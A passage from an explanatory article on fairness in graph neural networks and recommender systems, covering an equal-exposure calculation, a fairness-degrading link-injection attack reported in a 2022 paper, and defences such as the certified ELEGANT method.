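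$$\alpha = \tfrac12\left[r + \frac{r \cdot r p_1}{r p_1 + (1-r)(1-p_1)} + \frac{(1-r)\cdot r(1-p_0)}{r(1-p_0) + (1-r)p_0}\right]$$

For $r = 0.35$ and $p_0 = p_1 = 0.7$, this is 33.3%. Without equal exposure it would be 32.2%, so the intervention closes about 40% of the gap to 35%. The remaining gap comes from whom people accept, which equal exposure doesn't change.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) therefore recommends treating fairness as a long-term target, with interventions that adapt as the network responds. Few graph methods are built for this. In their 2023 survey, Chen and colleagues tabulated 30 methods and marked only one, FairEvolveGCN, as designed for graphs that change over time. With the others, a platform would have to repeat the edit as the graph changes, using current attributes each time.

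### Links added to cause unfairness

An attacker can also change links to make a model less fair. *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) showed that linking people who differ in both group and label has this effect. Message passing then mixes misleading features into their representations. A small number of links was enough, and accuracy did not drop significantly, so a platform that monitored only accuracy could miss the attack.

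Measures of homophily could also fail to detect it, because every one of these links crosses between groups, so each normally lowers assortativity and looks like an improvement. The same thing could happen when well-meant rewiring adds cross-group links to a training graph without regard to labels.

A platform can make such attacks harder by training only on links that both people accepted and by limiting how many links a new account can add. It should also compare error rates between groups before and after each retraining. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) describes a more formal defence called ELEGANT, which works with any GNN and doesn't require retraining. It certifies a model's fairness only against attacks up to a given size, so larger attacks can still succeed. The certificate is also of little use if the model was already unfair.
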